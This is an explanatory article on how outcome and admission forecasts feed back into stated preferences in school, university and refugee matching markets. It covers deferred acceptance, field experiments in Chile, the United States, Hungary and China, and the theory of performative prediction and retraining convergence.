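# Feedback loops between learned predictors and stated preferences in repeated matching markets

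## How does a predictor enter a repeated matching market?

In a matching market, two sides must accept each other and places are limited. Examples include students and schools, new doctors and hospitals, job seekers and employers, and the users of a dating service. Prices do not decide who goes where. A popular public school cannot raise its fee until demand falls to the number of places it has, so some procedure has to choose among the applicants, usually by asking each side what it wants. Many of these markets run every year. The schools are the returning side, with roughly the same number of places to fill each time, while the students are new.

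A family may have to rank a dozen schools without having visited any of them. To help, it may have a forecast of how a child like theirs would do at each school, or of how likely the child is to get in. Such forecasts are based on the records of earlier students. If families act on them, the forecasts change the preferences that families state, which changes who attends which school. The results of those students then go into the records used for next year's forecasts.

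### Matching by deferred acceptance

In a centralised market, each student submits a rank-order list of the schools they would accept. Each school also ranks the students, often by a score that combines exam marks with factors such as distance from home. Deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, turns these rankings into an assignment. In the student-proposing version, every student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally holds its highest-ranked applicants, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next school on their lists. A school may drop a student it already holds for a higher-ranked newcomer, which is why the acceptance is called deferred. The procedure stops when no rejected student has a school left to try.

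Take three students and three schools with one place each:

| Student | Rank-order list | Score at North | Score at South | Score at West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North, South, West | 70 | 85 | 80 |
| Ben | North, West, South | 80 | 65 | 70 |
| Chloe | South, North, West | 90 | 75 | 60 |

1. Ana and Ben apply to North, and Chloe applies to South. North holds Ben, who has the higher score there, and rejects Ana. South holds Chloe.
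2. Ana applies to South. Her 85 beats Chloe's 75, so South holds Ana and rejects Chloe.
3. Chloe applies to North. Her 90 beats Ben's 80, so North holds Chloe and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to West, which has a free place. Everyone now has a school, and the provisional places become final.

Ana goes to South, Ben to West and Chloe to North, so all three get their second choice. Ana and Chloe would both like to swap, since each has the other's first choice. But Ben would then have reason to object, because he prefers North to West and North ranks him above Ana. The original assignment is a stable matching, meaning that no student and school both prefer each other to the partners they got.

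A school's cutoff is the lowest score that gained a place there in a given round. In the example, the cutoffs are 90 at North, 85 at South and 70 at West. They summarize the whole assignment, because each student gets a place at the highest school on their own list whose cutoff they reach. An applicant who knew this year's cutoffs in advance would know exactly where they could get in. Nobody can know them in advance because they depend on everyone's lists, so people guess them from past rounds.

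### What a strategy-proof procedure guarantees

Under student-proposing deferred acceptance, no student can get a better school by submitting a false list, whatever the other students submit. Economists call a procedure with this property strategy-proof. (The guarantee covers the students, who do the proposing. A school can sometimes gain by misstating its ranking.)

Boston's school system used to assign students with a procedure that is not strategy-proof. In this procedure, now known as the Boston mechanism, every acceptance is immediately final. With the lists in the table, North would take Ben and South would take Chloe in the first step. Ana would then find both schools full and be assigned to West, her last choice, even though South ranks her above everyone else. She would have got into South if she had listed it first. Boston switched to deferred acceptance because it wanted a strategy-proof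 procedure, as Ionescu, Du and colleagues (2023) recount in *Strategic Behavior in Two-sided Matching Markets with Recommendation-enhanced Preference-formation*.

Even under deferred acceptance, students can safely rank schools honestly only if their lists can be long enough. Suppose each student could name only one school. If Ana honestly named North, she would lose to Ben and go unplaced, though she would have won a place by naming South. Many real markets limit the length of the list, so students there need some idea of their chances at each school.

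In a market with forecasts, though, the larger gap is that strategy-proofness concerns only how students turn their preferences into lists, not how they form those preferences. Suppose that Ana, before submitting her list, sees a forecast that she would do best at West, and moves West to the top, ahead of North and South. The three students then apply to three different schools in the first step, and the procedure stops there, with Ana at West, Ben at North and Chloe at South. Ana's change of mind has moved all three students and changed all three cutoffs. North's falls from 90 to 80, South's falls from 85 to 75, and West's rises from 70 to 80.

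Ana still has no reason to misreport, because she now wants West most and listing it first is her best option. But if the forecast was wrong, the procedure has worked as designed and still sent her to the school she would otherwise have ranked last.

### The loop in three phases

Ionescu and colleagues built a formal model of such a market. Earlier work on placing refugees had distinguished a modelling phase, in which analysts fit a predictor, from a matching phase, in which a procedure produces the assignment. Ionescu and colleagues added an interacting phase, in which the matched pairs spend time together and produce new results. This phase turns the system into a feedback loop.

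In the modelling phase, analysts fit a model to the market's history, a list of entries that each record a student, a school, a round and an outcome such as a test score. Fitting means choosing the parameters that give the smallest error on those entries. The fitted model can then predict the outcome for any student at any school, including pairs that have never occurred.

Each student begins the matching phase with their own opinions of the schools, then sees the model's predictions and revises those opinions in response. The matching procedure uses the revised preferences to assign places.

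In the interacting phase, students attend their schools. Their outcomes depend partly on what the schools do, and a school that understands the loop has a reason to act with next year's forecast in mind. The outcomes are added to the historical data, a new group of students arrives, and analysts refit the model. Refitting the model on data produced while the previous version was in use is called retraining.

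Ionescu and colleagues illustrate the revision step with an example. A school can either invest in extra preparation for a student, who then scores around 100 per cent on state tests, or not invest, in which case the student scores around 80. One student values schools A and B equally, at 80 each. The model predicts 100 for this student at A and 80 at B. If the student averages their own valuation with the prediction, A rises to (80 + 100) / 2 = 90, while B stays at (80 + 80) / 2 = 80. The forecast alone has turned a tie into a clear ranking with A first.

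The averaging is one case of a general rule:

new value = (1 − t) × own value + t × forecast

Here t is the student's trust in the model, between 0 and 1, and the example sets it to 0.5. Because the student began with a tie, any trust above zero would have put A first. If the student had preferred B to begin with, the same forecast would overturn a lead of up to 20 points at t = 0.5, but only about 2 points at t = 0.1. A predictor's influence therefore depends on how undecided people are as well as how much they trust it. In an earlier version of the work, *Incentives in Two-sided Matching Markets with Prediction-enhanced Preference-formation*, Ionescu, Du and colleagues (2021) ran simulations with trust at 0.5 and at 1. Under the rule above, a trust of 1 means that the forecast replaces the student's own view.

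The history contains outcomes only for pairs that the procedure matched, so a wrong forecast can go uncorrected. Suppose the model forecasts a final exam mark of 60 for Ana at West and 55 at South. She lists West first, goes there and gets 60. The next model, fitted to a record that includes her result, again forecasts 60 at West for students like her, and they also list West first. Even if these students would have got 75 at South, none of them goes there, so the history never includes a result that contradicts the forecast of 55.

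This example separates three easily confused questions about a feedback loop: whether it settles, whether the forecast is accurate where it settles, and whether the students are better off there. The loop does settle, because the forecast and the lists repeat from year to year. The forecast is then exactly right for every student whose result anyone can check, but the students lose 15 marks each. A school district that monitored only the model's error would miss this loss.

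### Kinds of forecast, and ways a list can change

The forecasts discussed so far are outcome forecasts, which predict how well a student would do at a school. They are trained on the results of matched pairs, so their influence on matches shows up in the training data only after the students have spent a year or more at their schools.

An admission forecast estimates the chance that a student would get a place. It is trained on past cutoffs and admissions, which are available as soon as a round ends. The other applicants jointly determine the outcome it predicts. A school's effect on a student's marks might stay much the same whoever else applies, but the school's cutoff moves whenever enough people change their lists. In the three-student example, a change to one student's list was enough to move it.

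The crudest predictor is last year's figure, which people use as this year's guess without any model. If North's prospectus prints last year's cutoff of 90, an applicant with a score of 85 may leave North off a short list, which would be a mistake if this year's cutoff falls to 80. Printing the new figure each year in effect retrains the predictor. The figure can also concern quality, as when parents judge a school by last year's average test score.

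A student may move a school up or down her list for three reasons. First, her belief about the odds may change, as when Ana drops North because she thinks she will not get in. Under deferred acceptance, she has nothing to gain by this if her list can be any length, but she may if its length is capped. Second, her belief about quality may change. Ana still wants good exam results, but now thinks she will get them at West. Third, her taste may change, so that she wants something different from a school.

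All of these can produce the same list. An analyst who sees West move from third place to first cannot tell from the list alone which of them happened, and may read every change as a change of taste. A field experiment in the Charlotte-Mecklenburg school district in North Carolina suggests how large that mistake could be. The researchers picked schools at random and gave the students there, along with the usual choice forms, a simplified sheet showing the average test scores of the schools on offer, in some cases with estimated odds of admission. Families who got the sheets chose schools with higher average scores. According to *Preferences, Information, and Parental Choice Behavior in Public School Choice*, the increase was equivalent to doubling the implicit preference for academic performance, which is the weight on test scores that an economist would infer from the parents' choices. Participation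 in the choice programme was also 23 per cent higher among parents who got the sheets, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Parents Respond to School Performance Fact Sheets*.

Because the participating schools were chosen at random, we can reasonably attribute the change to the sheets. Parents probably cared about academic results already but had found the information too hard to get. It is much less plausible that a sheet of figures made them care twice as much. Information supplied one year can therefore look like a new preference in the next year's data, which is a problem for a model that learns from rank-order lists.

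### A school recommender and a refugee placement tool

Charlotte-Mecklenburg also had an early predictor for school choice. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2001 United States law, students at schools that missed their targets two years in a row could transfer to a school that was meeting them. Few did so, 5.6 per cent of those eligible by the highest nationwide estimate. In focus groups, parents said, among other things, that they did not know their options or feared making a choice that would harm their child. Wilson, Leland and colleagues responded with SmartChoice, an online system that recommended schools for an individual child, which they described in *The Law of Choice and the Decision Not to Decide* (2008).

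SmartChoice used an outcome forecast, which estimated how much attending a particular school would add to a particular student's growth in mathematics and reading scores. The team fitted linear regressions to records of about 74,000 students in grades 3 to 8 from 2004 to 2006, accounting for prior scores, parents' education, learning disabilities and other student characteristics. Because the district's neighbourhoods were segregated, some schools had taught hardly any students of certain kinds, so the team fitted separate models for 18 combinations of characteristics to make the margin of error suitably wide where data were scarce. The system then discarded schools where a child was predicted to do worse than at the school they were already scheduled to attend, and ranked the rest.

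Wilson and colleagues found that students who had moved to a school the model favoured for them improved more than both students who had moved to other schools and students who had not moved. This is encouraging but not decisive, because those earlier families chose schools themselves, and the ones who chose schools the model favoured may have differed in other ways.

The team deliberately did not remove the effect of a school's intake, such as its share of poor students, from the forecasts, reasoning that parents care about what their child will actually experience. This is sensible when advising one family, but it makes the forecast for a school depend on who attends it, and recommendations that many families followed would change who attends. This feedback was not a danger in 2008, because the pilot had just over 50 users, whose choices could hardly have shifted a model fitted to 74,000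 students.

Refugee placement uses outcome forecasts on a larger scale, but not to advise the people being placed. GeoMatch, a tool from the Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, predicts how likely a refugee is to find work in each possible location. An optimisation step then recommends locations to raise total predicted employment within the quotas. Ionescu and colleagues fit such systems into their framework by treating the predictions as the locations' preferences over refugees. The refugees' own wishes may have little influence. In Switzerland, the authorities consider them only in narrow legal cases such as close family ties or health needs. Refugee placement therefore has modelling, matching and interacting phases, but it is not a full matching market, in which both sides must accept each other.

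For years the evidence that such tools raise employment came from backtests, which estimate what would have happened if the tool had placed past refugees. Backtests that rely on the prediction models themselves are hard to trust, because an optimiser picks the location with the highest predicted employment, and the highest prediction is disproportionately likely to be too high. This effect is known as the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) demonstrates it in a simulated resettlement system designed so that no assignment policy could change the expected employment rate. Every evaluation that relied on the models still showed a gain, even though the models were accurate and well calibrated.

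A randomised trial avoids this problem because it counts the jobs that people found. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such trial for refugee matching. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration placed about 2,000 cases, each a person or a family, in the country's 26 cantons. GeoMatch recommended the canton for half of them, and the other half got one drawn at random under identical quotas, so the tool could not do better simply by sending more people to places with more jobs. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew how each canton had been chosen.

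Over the first three years, the share of months in work was 2.2 percentage points higher for refugees in the GeoMatch group than for those in the comparison group, where it was 22.3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.05 to 4.33 points, barely excludes zero. At 36 months, the share of cases with an adult in work was 5.2 points higher, on a base of 47.7 per cent. Nearly all of the benefit came from people placed in 2022 and 2023. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for those placed in 2020 and 2021, probably because the pandemic had disrupted the labour market from which the model had learned. A predictor's training data can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to the predictor's own influence.

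The tool is still being piloted. Bansak and colleagues list Switzerland, the Netherlands, the United States and Canada as countries that have tried tools of this type. In Stanford's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*, the lab describes current pilots with the Dutch and Swiss governments. The American agency Global Refuge adopted GeoMatch in April 2023. The first version there focused on speeding up placements and spreading them evenly across sites, with employment recommendations to follow, according to Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement*. Officers can override any recommendation, but in the Swiss trial about 97 per cent of placements matched the recommended canton.

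With compliance that high, the model's advice nearly determines its own future training data. Analysts retrained the model roughly every quarter during the trial, but its advice had little time to affect that data. The model learns from employment over three full years, so the first cases it helped to place, in January 2020, could not enter the training data as complete records until early 2023, a few months before the trial stopped taking new cases. Until then, each retraining used data on people whom officers had placed without the tool.

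## Do predictions change the preferences people state?

Placement officers in the Swiss refugee trial followed nearly all of the tool's recommendations, but students who write their own rank-order lists can ignore a forecast. If every student did, there would be no feedback loop. Researchers have run field experiments in Chile, the United States, China and Hungary to test how students respond.

Most of these experiments gave students information about their odds of admission. Under deferred acceptance, when lists can be any length, this information should not affect the lists students submit, but in practice it changed many of them.

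### How overconfidence shortens a list

Standard theory assumes that students already know which schools are available and how much they like each one. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. In their model, getting to know a school takes effort, and people stop looking once they feel sure enough of getting a place.

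A student starts with a few schools she knows. She can pay a search cost, in time and trouble, to find one more and add it to her list. A school at the bottom of the list matters only if every school above it rejects her, so the gain from adding it is

gain = chance that all the listed schools reject her × chance that the new school admits her × value of a place there

where the value is measured against having no place at all. She keeps searching as long as the gain she expects exceeds the cost.

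Suppose an applicant has listed two schools, each with an 80 per cent chance of rejecting her. A third school has a 50 per cent chance of admitting her, and a place there is worth 10 units to her. If the schools' decisions are independent, the chance that both listed schools reject her is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the expected gain from adding the third is 0.64 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.2. Now suppose she thinks every rejection is half as likely as it is. She puts the chance of two rejections at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and her chance of admission to the third school at 0.75, so she expects a gain of only 0.16 × 0.75 × 10 = 1.2. If searching costs 2 units, she stops, although she would have continued with accurate beliefs.

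Overconfidence can also encourage search, because it makes a new school look easier to get into. Arteaga and colleagues prove that, for a school at the bottom of the list, the discouraging effect is larger once overconfidence is high enough. A warning can then restart the search, but applicants still know about the schools they have already found, so the model predicts that warnings will lengthen lists and cause few deletions.

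A survey of Chilean school applicants in 2020 fits this account. The government sent it after the application deadline but before the results, and 48,929 families completed it, about 13 per cent of those invited. When asked why they had not added more schools, 35 per cent gave the most common answer, that they expected a place at one already on their list. Only 17 per cent said they knew a randomly chosen nearby school well. Applicants who ran some real risk of getting no place estimated their chance of getting one at 76 per cent on average, when it was actually 44 per cent. Even those with almost no chance put it at nearly 70 per cent.

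### Warnings at the moment of submission

Chile uses deferred acceptance to assign pupils to nearly all its public and voucher-funded schools, and families can list as many schools as they like. From 2017 the application website warned families whose lists looked risky. ConsiliumBots, a non-profit that one of the paper's authors founded, estimated the risk by simulation. It took each school's number of places and drew a simulated set of applicants from real lists, using the previous year's lists for the first few days of a round and then the lists already submitted in the current round. Chilean schools break ties by lottery, so it ran the matching procedure 500 times with new lottery numbers each time and counted how often a given kind of applicant missed out at each school.

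If a list had more than a 30 per cent chance of leaving the child without a place, a message appeared when the family clicked to submit it. The message explained that many families were applying to the same schools and suggested adding more schools to the list. The family could still submit the list unchanged.

A list with a 31 per cent risk of getting no place differs little from one with a 29 per cent risk, except that only the first triggered the warning. Arteaga and colleagues therefore estimated the warning's effect by comparing about 41,000 applications on either side of the threshold between 2018 and 2020. The warning caused 21.6 per cent of applicants who received it to add at least one school. The risk of getting no place fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points (13 per cent) among everyone warned, and by 15.5 points (58 per cent) among those who added schools because of the warning.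 The paper's abstract gives the larger figure, which excludes the nearly four in five warned applicants whom the warning did not prompt to add a school.

Families added nearly all the new schools at the bottom of their lists. The warning had no detectable effect on which school they put first or on whether they dropped any schools, as the search model predicts. Those who responded ended up at schools that raise test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more, although that estimate is only about twice its standard error.

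An estimate made at the threshold might not hold for applicants with much riskier lists. In a randomised trial in 2020, some applicants whose lists were still risky after the first message received an extra WhatsApp warning. By the deadline, the extra warning had led another 4.4 per cent of them to add a school, and the response was not limited to those near the threshold. A smaller effect is to be expected because these applicants had already ignored at least one warning.

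The risk estimate seems to matter more than the encouragement. In 2016 the ministry sent some applicants messages that recommended longer lists without mentioning risk. The share who added a school rose by 1.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2021 a message about the average risk across applicants had about half the effect of a message about the applicant's own risk.

The school district of New Haven, Connecticut, tried something similar in 2020, on a much smaller scale and with a cap on the length of lists. A week before the deadline, it emailed the 740 applicants whose estimated risk exceeded 50 per cent a link to a simulator where they could test other lists. Near the threshold, the email led 13.8 per cent to lengthen their lists, and their risk fell by 42 per cent. The district also emailed randomly chosen applicants below the threshold, recommending the simulator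 without mentioning their risk. These applicants behaved no differently from those who got no email.

### Applicants who aim too low

Some applicants overestimate their chances and list too few safe options, while others underestimate their chances and leave out programmes they could have got into. Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, found both errors among applicants to Chile's selective universities, where exam scores and school grades decide who gets in. In a 2020 survey, they asked 10,390 applicants with room left on their lists which programme they would most like to attend. About 31 per cent had left that programme off their list, and another 9 per cent had ranked it below something else.

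Nearly a third of the applicants left their favourite programme off their lists. Most of them lost nothing by this, because only 8 per cent of them had any real chance of getting in. But anyone who trains a model on the lists and treats them as preferences would wrongly conclude that these applicants did not want their favourite programme.

In the 2022 admissions round, the researchers and the education ministry built a personal web page for every student who applied in the first two days of the five-day window. Students could revise their lists until the deadline. The content of the page varied at random:

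- Some students saw only general information, such as tuition fees and the length of each programme.
- Some also saw the cutoffs from the previous two years next to their own score.
- Some saw the cutoffs together with alerts based on their estimated chances. The alerts recommended safer programmes to students who might get no place, and more ambitious ones to students who were almost certain of their first choice.
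- Some saw the general information with suggestions of other fields of study, including typical pay and employment.

Of the 107,663 students in the experiment, 30,709 opened their page, and the main analysis covers 29,905 of them. Showing cutoffs, with or without alerts, raised the share of students who changed their lists from a base of 13.5 per cent by a little over one percentage point. Only the version with alerts clearly improved on the original lists. Among students whose first list would have left them without a place, the alerts raised the share who got one from 2.8 to 4.0 per cent. Among those who would have had a place anyway, the share who moved to a programme they ranked higher rose from 3.3 to 3.9 per cent.

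The paper correctly reports these gains as relative increases of 44 and 20 per cent, but this makes changes of about one percentage point or less sound larger. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, both have p-values of about 0.10, so neither is well established on its own. The evidence is stronger for a longer-term outcome. The share of students who gained from revising their list and were still in the same programme two years later rose from 2.1 to 2.8 per cent, with a corrected p-value of 0.01.

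The ministry extended the pages to the whole country in 2023. A new scoring scale had made earlier cutoffs useless that year, so the pages showed the score of the last student each programme would admit if the early applications were final. Because every applicant had a page, Larroucau and colleagues sent WhatsApp reminders to a random set of students and estimated the effect on those who opened their page because of the reminder. Opening it raised their chance of changing the list by 11.8 percentage points, from a base of 23.2 per cent. Among students whose first list would have left them unplaced, it raised the chance of a place by 3.5 percentage points, from a base of 6.0 per cent. The effects are larger than in 2022, but the students were different, the pages covered more programmes, and applicants had less other information that year.

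*Yes, You Can!* (Keller, Takács and Elwert, 2021) reports a trial in 26 Hungarian primary schools that dealt only with pupils who underestimate their chances of admission. Hungarian pupils choose between academic and vocational secondary schools at about 14, and the academic grammar schools supply most university students. Pupils can list any number of schools, so they lose nothing by ranking a grammar school first, even if it rejects them. Keller, Takács and Elwert suspected that able pupils still held back from applying because they overestimated the entry standards.

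In the treated schools, a coach met the best-connected fifth of each class four months before applications were due. She showed them the lowest and median grades of pupils admitted to each nearby grammar school the year before, and had them compare their own grades with these. About 95 per cent of pupils in the study had grades good enough for at least one of these schools. The share of coached pupils who planned to apply to a grammar school rose from 50 per cent just before the session to 71 per cent just after.

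By the time of the real applications, the difference had mostly gone. The trial found no significant average effect on applications or admissions, either for the coached pupils or for the classmates they were supposed to tell. Both did rise among coached pupils who had already wanted a grammar school but doubted their chances. This fits the theory, but a result from one subgroup of such a small sample needs to be replicated. The study covered 667 pupils, and only 155 of them, in treated and control schools combined, were in the well-connected group. It was designed to detect an effect of about 20 percentage points on that group, and the estimate was about 9. An effect of that size would be well worth having, but the trial was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

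### Teaching students to make their own forecasts

Chinese university applicants know their exam scores before they apply, but they have to guess this year's cutoffs from those of earlier years. Exams vary in difficulty from year to year, so a student first has to convert her score into a rank among all candidates. Ye estimates in *Improving College Choice in Centralized Admissions* that about 65 per cent of students in Ningxia, one of China's poorest provinces, failed to do this. More than a quarter ended up at colleges whose students had clearly lower scores, or at no college.

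Ye tested a remedy with 32,834 students in 31 high schools in 2016. Twelve schools handed out a guidebook on how to predict admission chances, seven offered the guidebook with a three-hour workshop, and twelve served as controls. The guidebook explained how to convert scores, how to combine ambitious and safe choices, and why the ambitious ones should come first. Students in this system can list only a few colleges, so they need to consider their chances of admission.

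The outcome was an index of how selective and highly rated a student's college was, given the student's exam score. It rose by 0.094 standard deviations in the guidebook schools and by 0.076 in the schools with workshops. The workshop may still have helped those who went. Only 42 per cent of students attended, by a rough count, and the others at those schools did not get the guidebook either. Ye suggests an effect of around 0.18 standard deviations for attenders, assuming nobody else in the school benefited.

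The index gives students without a college place a value below that of the weakest college open to them, so getting any of them admitted raises the average considerably. When Ye left out the students without a place, the estimated gains fell to about 0.03, a figure he regards as biased downwards. The drop still suggests that much of the measured improvement came from students who would otherwise have had no place. The direct estimate of that effect, an extra 2 to 3 percentage points admitted, is imprecise.

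Treated students were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to list a mix of ambitious and safe colleges, and to rank them in a sensible order. They did not noticeably change the tuition levels or fields of study they chose. They listed more colleges outside Ningxia, but the guidebook had encouraged this because the province has few strong colleges.

### Information about pay

All of these interventions dealt with the chance of getting in, but another experiment with the same year's applicants in Ningxia dealt with what a degree might be worth. 丁, 杜 and colleagues (2021) report the experiment in *信息干预对高考志愿专业选择的影响*, a Chinese study of how information affects the choice of major.

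In late May 2016, before the university entrance exam, final-year students at 17 high schools guessed the starting salaries of graduates in different fields in a questionnaire. They then saw the actual averages for 2015, which ranged from 40,000 yuan a year in the arts to 55,000 in agriculture, with engineering at 51,000 and medicine at 42,000.

Immediately afterwards, 22 per cent of the students said the figures had changed how they ranked the fields, and 64 per cent said they had not. Rural and poorer students were more likely to report a change. Students who already had a field in mind were less likely to report one, as the averaging rule of Ionescu and colleagues would predict.

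In the lists they submitted a month later, however, the fields they put first were on average no better paid than those chosen by students at schools outside the survey. 丁 and colleagues did find a small shift among rural students, whose first-listed fields paid about 163 yuan a year more, or 0.3 per cent. That would close roughly 30 per cent of the gap between rural and urban students' choices, but only because the gap was small. There is weaker evidence that the informed students also entered slightly better-paid fields, as the effect is significant in only some of the paper's analyses.

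In the Chilean university experiment, too, information about pay had little effect. Students who saw suggested fields with their typical earnings applied much as the group with general information did. But the suggestions were vague, because the ministry did not let the page recommend particular programmes. The test-score sheets in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, which covered specific schools and came with the choice form, had a much clearer effect.

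Timing may explain much of this. The Chilean school warning appeared as families submitted their applications, and Ye's guidebook arrived when students were about to apply. The Hungarian session came four months before the deadline and the Ningxia salary figures about a month before, and in both cases the changes of mind people reported largely did not show up in their submitted lists. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that timing is the cause. Still, studies of how strongly a predictor feeds back into a market should measure submitted lists, since a survey taken just after people see the forecast is likely to overstate the effect.

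### Odds, quality or taste

The experiments differ in how well they can tell whether a list changed because of beliefs about the odds, beliefs about quality or tastes.

| Study | Beliefs about odds | Beliefs about quality | Tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arteaga and colleagues | Moved: expected chance at the first choice fell by 4.9 points | Not measured separately | No change in how satisfied applicants would be with their first choice |
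| Larroucau and colleagues | Moved for some groups, mainly about safer programmes left off the list | No change in beliefs about earnings among students who saw cutoffs or alerts | Not tested separately |
| Ye | Not surveyed; the lists suggest better predictions | Not surveyed | Little change in listed fields or tuition; location shifted |
| 丁 and colleagues | Not measured | Probably moved, but the survey did not ask for new salary estimates | Not measured separately |
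| Keller and colleagues | Moved: from 6.5 to 7.7 on a scale of 0 to 10, just after the session | Not measured | Not measured separately |

The strongest evidence is that predictions change stated preferences by changing people's beliefs about their odds of admission. The Chilean school study is the most convincing test, because it measured beliefs and liking separately and compared applicants on either side of the same threshold. Its survey shows no sign that the warning changed tastes, although a message that many families want a school could make it seem better. The survey could have missed such a change, because applicants just below the threshold rated their first choice at 6.9 out of 7 on average, which left almost no room for an increase. The question also did not cover the schools further down the list, where applicants made nearly all their changes.

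Ye's evidence on tastes is less direct. He infers them from the fields, fees and locations on students' lists, but students choose these partly based on where they think they can get in. The stable pattern makes a large change in tastes unlikely, but it cannot show that neither tastes nor beliefs about admission changed.

The change in the lists is enough for the feedback loop. If a model treated every school on the Chilean lists as equally good evidence of what families want, its estimates of the added schools' appeal would rise, even though families added those schools in response to risk.

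### What happens to the next forecast

These experiments measure how advice affects the people who receive it. They show that advice changes the preferences people state, but not what happens when a model is then trained on the changed lists. Showing that would require comparing such a model with one trained on lists that earlier advice had not changed.

The Chilean school platform ran such a loop. In 2020, its forecasts for the first few days relied on lists from 2019, some of which had been lengthened in response to that year's warnings. The warnings probably changed the data only modestly. About 20 per cent of applicants between 2018 and 2020 had lists risky enough for a warning. If 21.6 per cent of them added a school, as applicants near the threshold did, the warnings altered roughly 4 per cent of all lists. The additions were spread unevenly across schools, though. About a third of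 the applicants who responded added a school with places to spare, where a few more applications would barely affect anyone's chances, but the same number at a nearly full school could change the forecast for everyone who listed it.

Families kept responding to the warning, which led 17.6 per cent of applicants near the threshold to add a school in 2018, 22.4 per cent in 2019 and 22.3 per cent in 2020. The effect was no weaker in places that had used the platform for longer. A feedback loop needs this kind of steady response to continue from one year to the next. The forecasts were much closer to the true risks than the applicants' own guesses, although they slightly understated the risk for the riskiest lists. Arteaga and colleagues do not examine whether earlier warnings made later forecasts better or worse.

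A similar loop occurred within a few days on the 2023 university pages. The pages showed provisional cutoffs based on students' early lists. Students revised their lists after seeing these cutoffs, and the revised lists helped determine the final cutoffs. A student who dropped a programme because its provisional cutoff was just above her score may have helped lower its final cutoff.

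## When does repeated retraining settle?

Any published forecast can change its own outcome if people act on it, as the provisional cutoffs on Chile's university pages could. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this made economic forecasting impossible with economic theory and statistics alone (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*). Later work has shown that a correct forecast often exists and that retraining sometimes finds it.

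### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to the pessimistic view, and Herbert Simon made a similar argument. All three asked whether any forecast could still come true after everyone had read it. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, and Simon wrote about elections, where a poll can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

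Suppose a website publishes a forecast of the percentage of applicants who will get into a programme, and people react to it. Each possible forecast from 0 to 100 leads to some actual percentage. On a graph of the actual percentage against the forecast, the curve starts on or above the diagonal where the two are equal, because the result cannot be below 0. It ends on or below the diagonal, because the result cannot exceed 100. If people's reaction is continuous, the curve has no jumps and must meet the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point is correct even though people have reacted to it.

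The argument holds whatever people's reasons for reacting, but it doesn't show that only one forecast would come true if published, or how to find one that would. The curve may meet the diagonal at several points, and the forecast at each of them would come true. Suppose the actual percentage falls by one point for every point the forecast rises, so that a forecast of 30 produces a result of 70, and a forecast of 70 produces 30. A forecast of 50 would be correct, but a website that starts with a forecast of 30 and then uses each year's result as the next year's forecast will alternate between 30 and 70 forever.

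### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) extended the question to machine learning, where a model makes a separate forecast for each person. It describes people's reaction with a distribution map, which assigns to each possible model the data that would result from using it. For a school forecast, those data would include who applied, who went where and what marks they got. Analysts do not know the map and see only the data that result from the current model.

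A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error once each model's effect on the data is counted. An analyst can check stability fairly easily by refitting the model on current data and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is harder to check, because the analyst generally cannot tell from current data how well an unused model would perform if people reacted to it.

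Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for an exam. Half the students on a course are well prepared and half are not. If every student saw a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of passing, 70 per cent of the well-prepared group and 30 per cent of the other group would pass. Forecasts encourage or discourage students, so for each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50, the pass rate rises or falls by 0.2 points.

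| Model | Well prepared: forecast | Well prepared: pass rate | Less prepared: forecast | Less prepared: pass rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts match the results. The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated for both groups, but their error is lower because they make individual results more predictable. This happens partly because the forecasts discourage the less-prepared students, so fewer of them pass. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and a school would have good reason to prefer the stable model.

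### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining leads to a stable model. It relies on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity** is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two datasets is the average distance that data points would have to travel, by the shortest arrangement, to turn one dataset into the other. If a new model raised every student's mark by 3 and changed nothing else, the distance would be 3.
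- **Curvature** is how sharply the error is guaranteed to rise as the parameters move away from their best values. If curvature is low, very different models fit almost equally well, so a small change in the data can send the refitted model a long way.
- **Smoothness** is a ceiling on how fast the slope of the error can change when the parameters or a data point move by one unit. Confusingly, a larger number means a less smooth error.

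Retraining converges to a single stable point, whatever the starting model, if

sensitivity < curvature / smoothness

When the forecast is a single number judged by squared error, curvature and smoothness are both 2. The condition then requires a sensitivity below 1, which means that a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by a smaller amount.

The proof compares what happens to two different models after one round:

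1. Analysts put each model to use. The two resulting datasets differ by at most the sensitivity times the distance between the models.
2. This difference in the data changes the slope of the average error by at most the smoothness times the distance between the datasets.
3. Refitting moves the parameters until the slope is zero again. Because of the curvature, this takes a move no larger than the change in slope divided by the curvature.

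The distance between the two refitted models is therefore at most the old distance times sensitivity × smoothness / curvature. If that factor is below 1, every round of retraining brings the models closer together. There cannot then be two stable models, because retraining would leave the distance between them unchanged. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9 per cent of the initial distance to the stable model.

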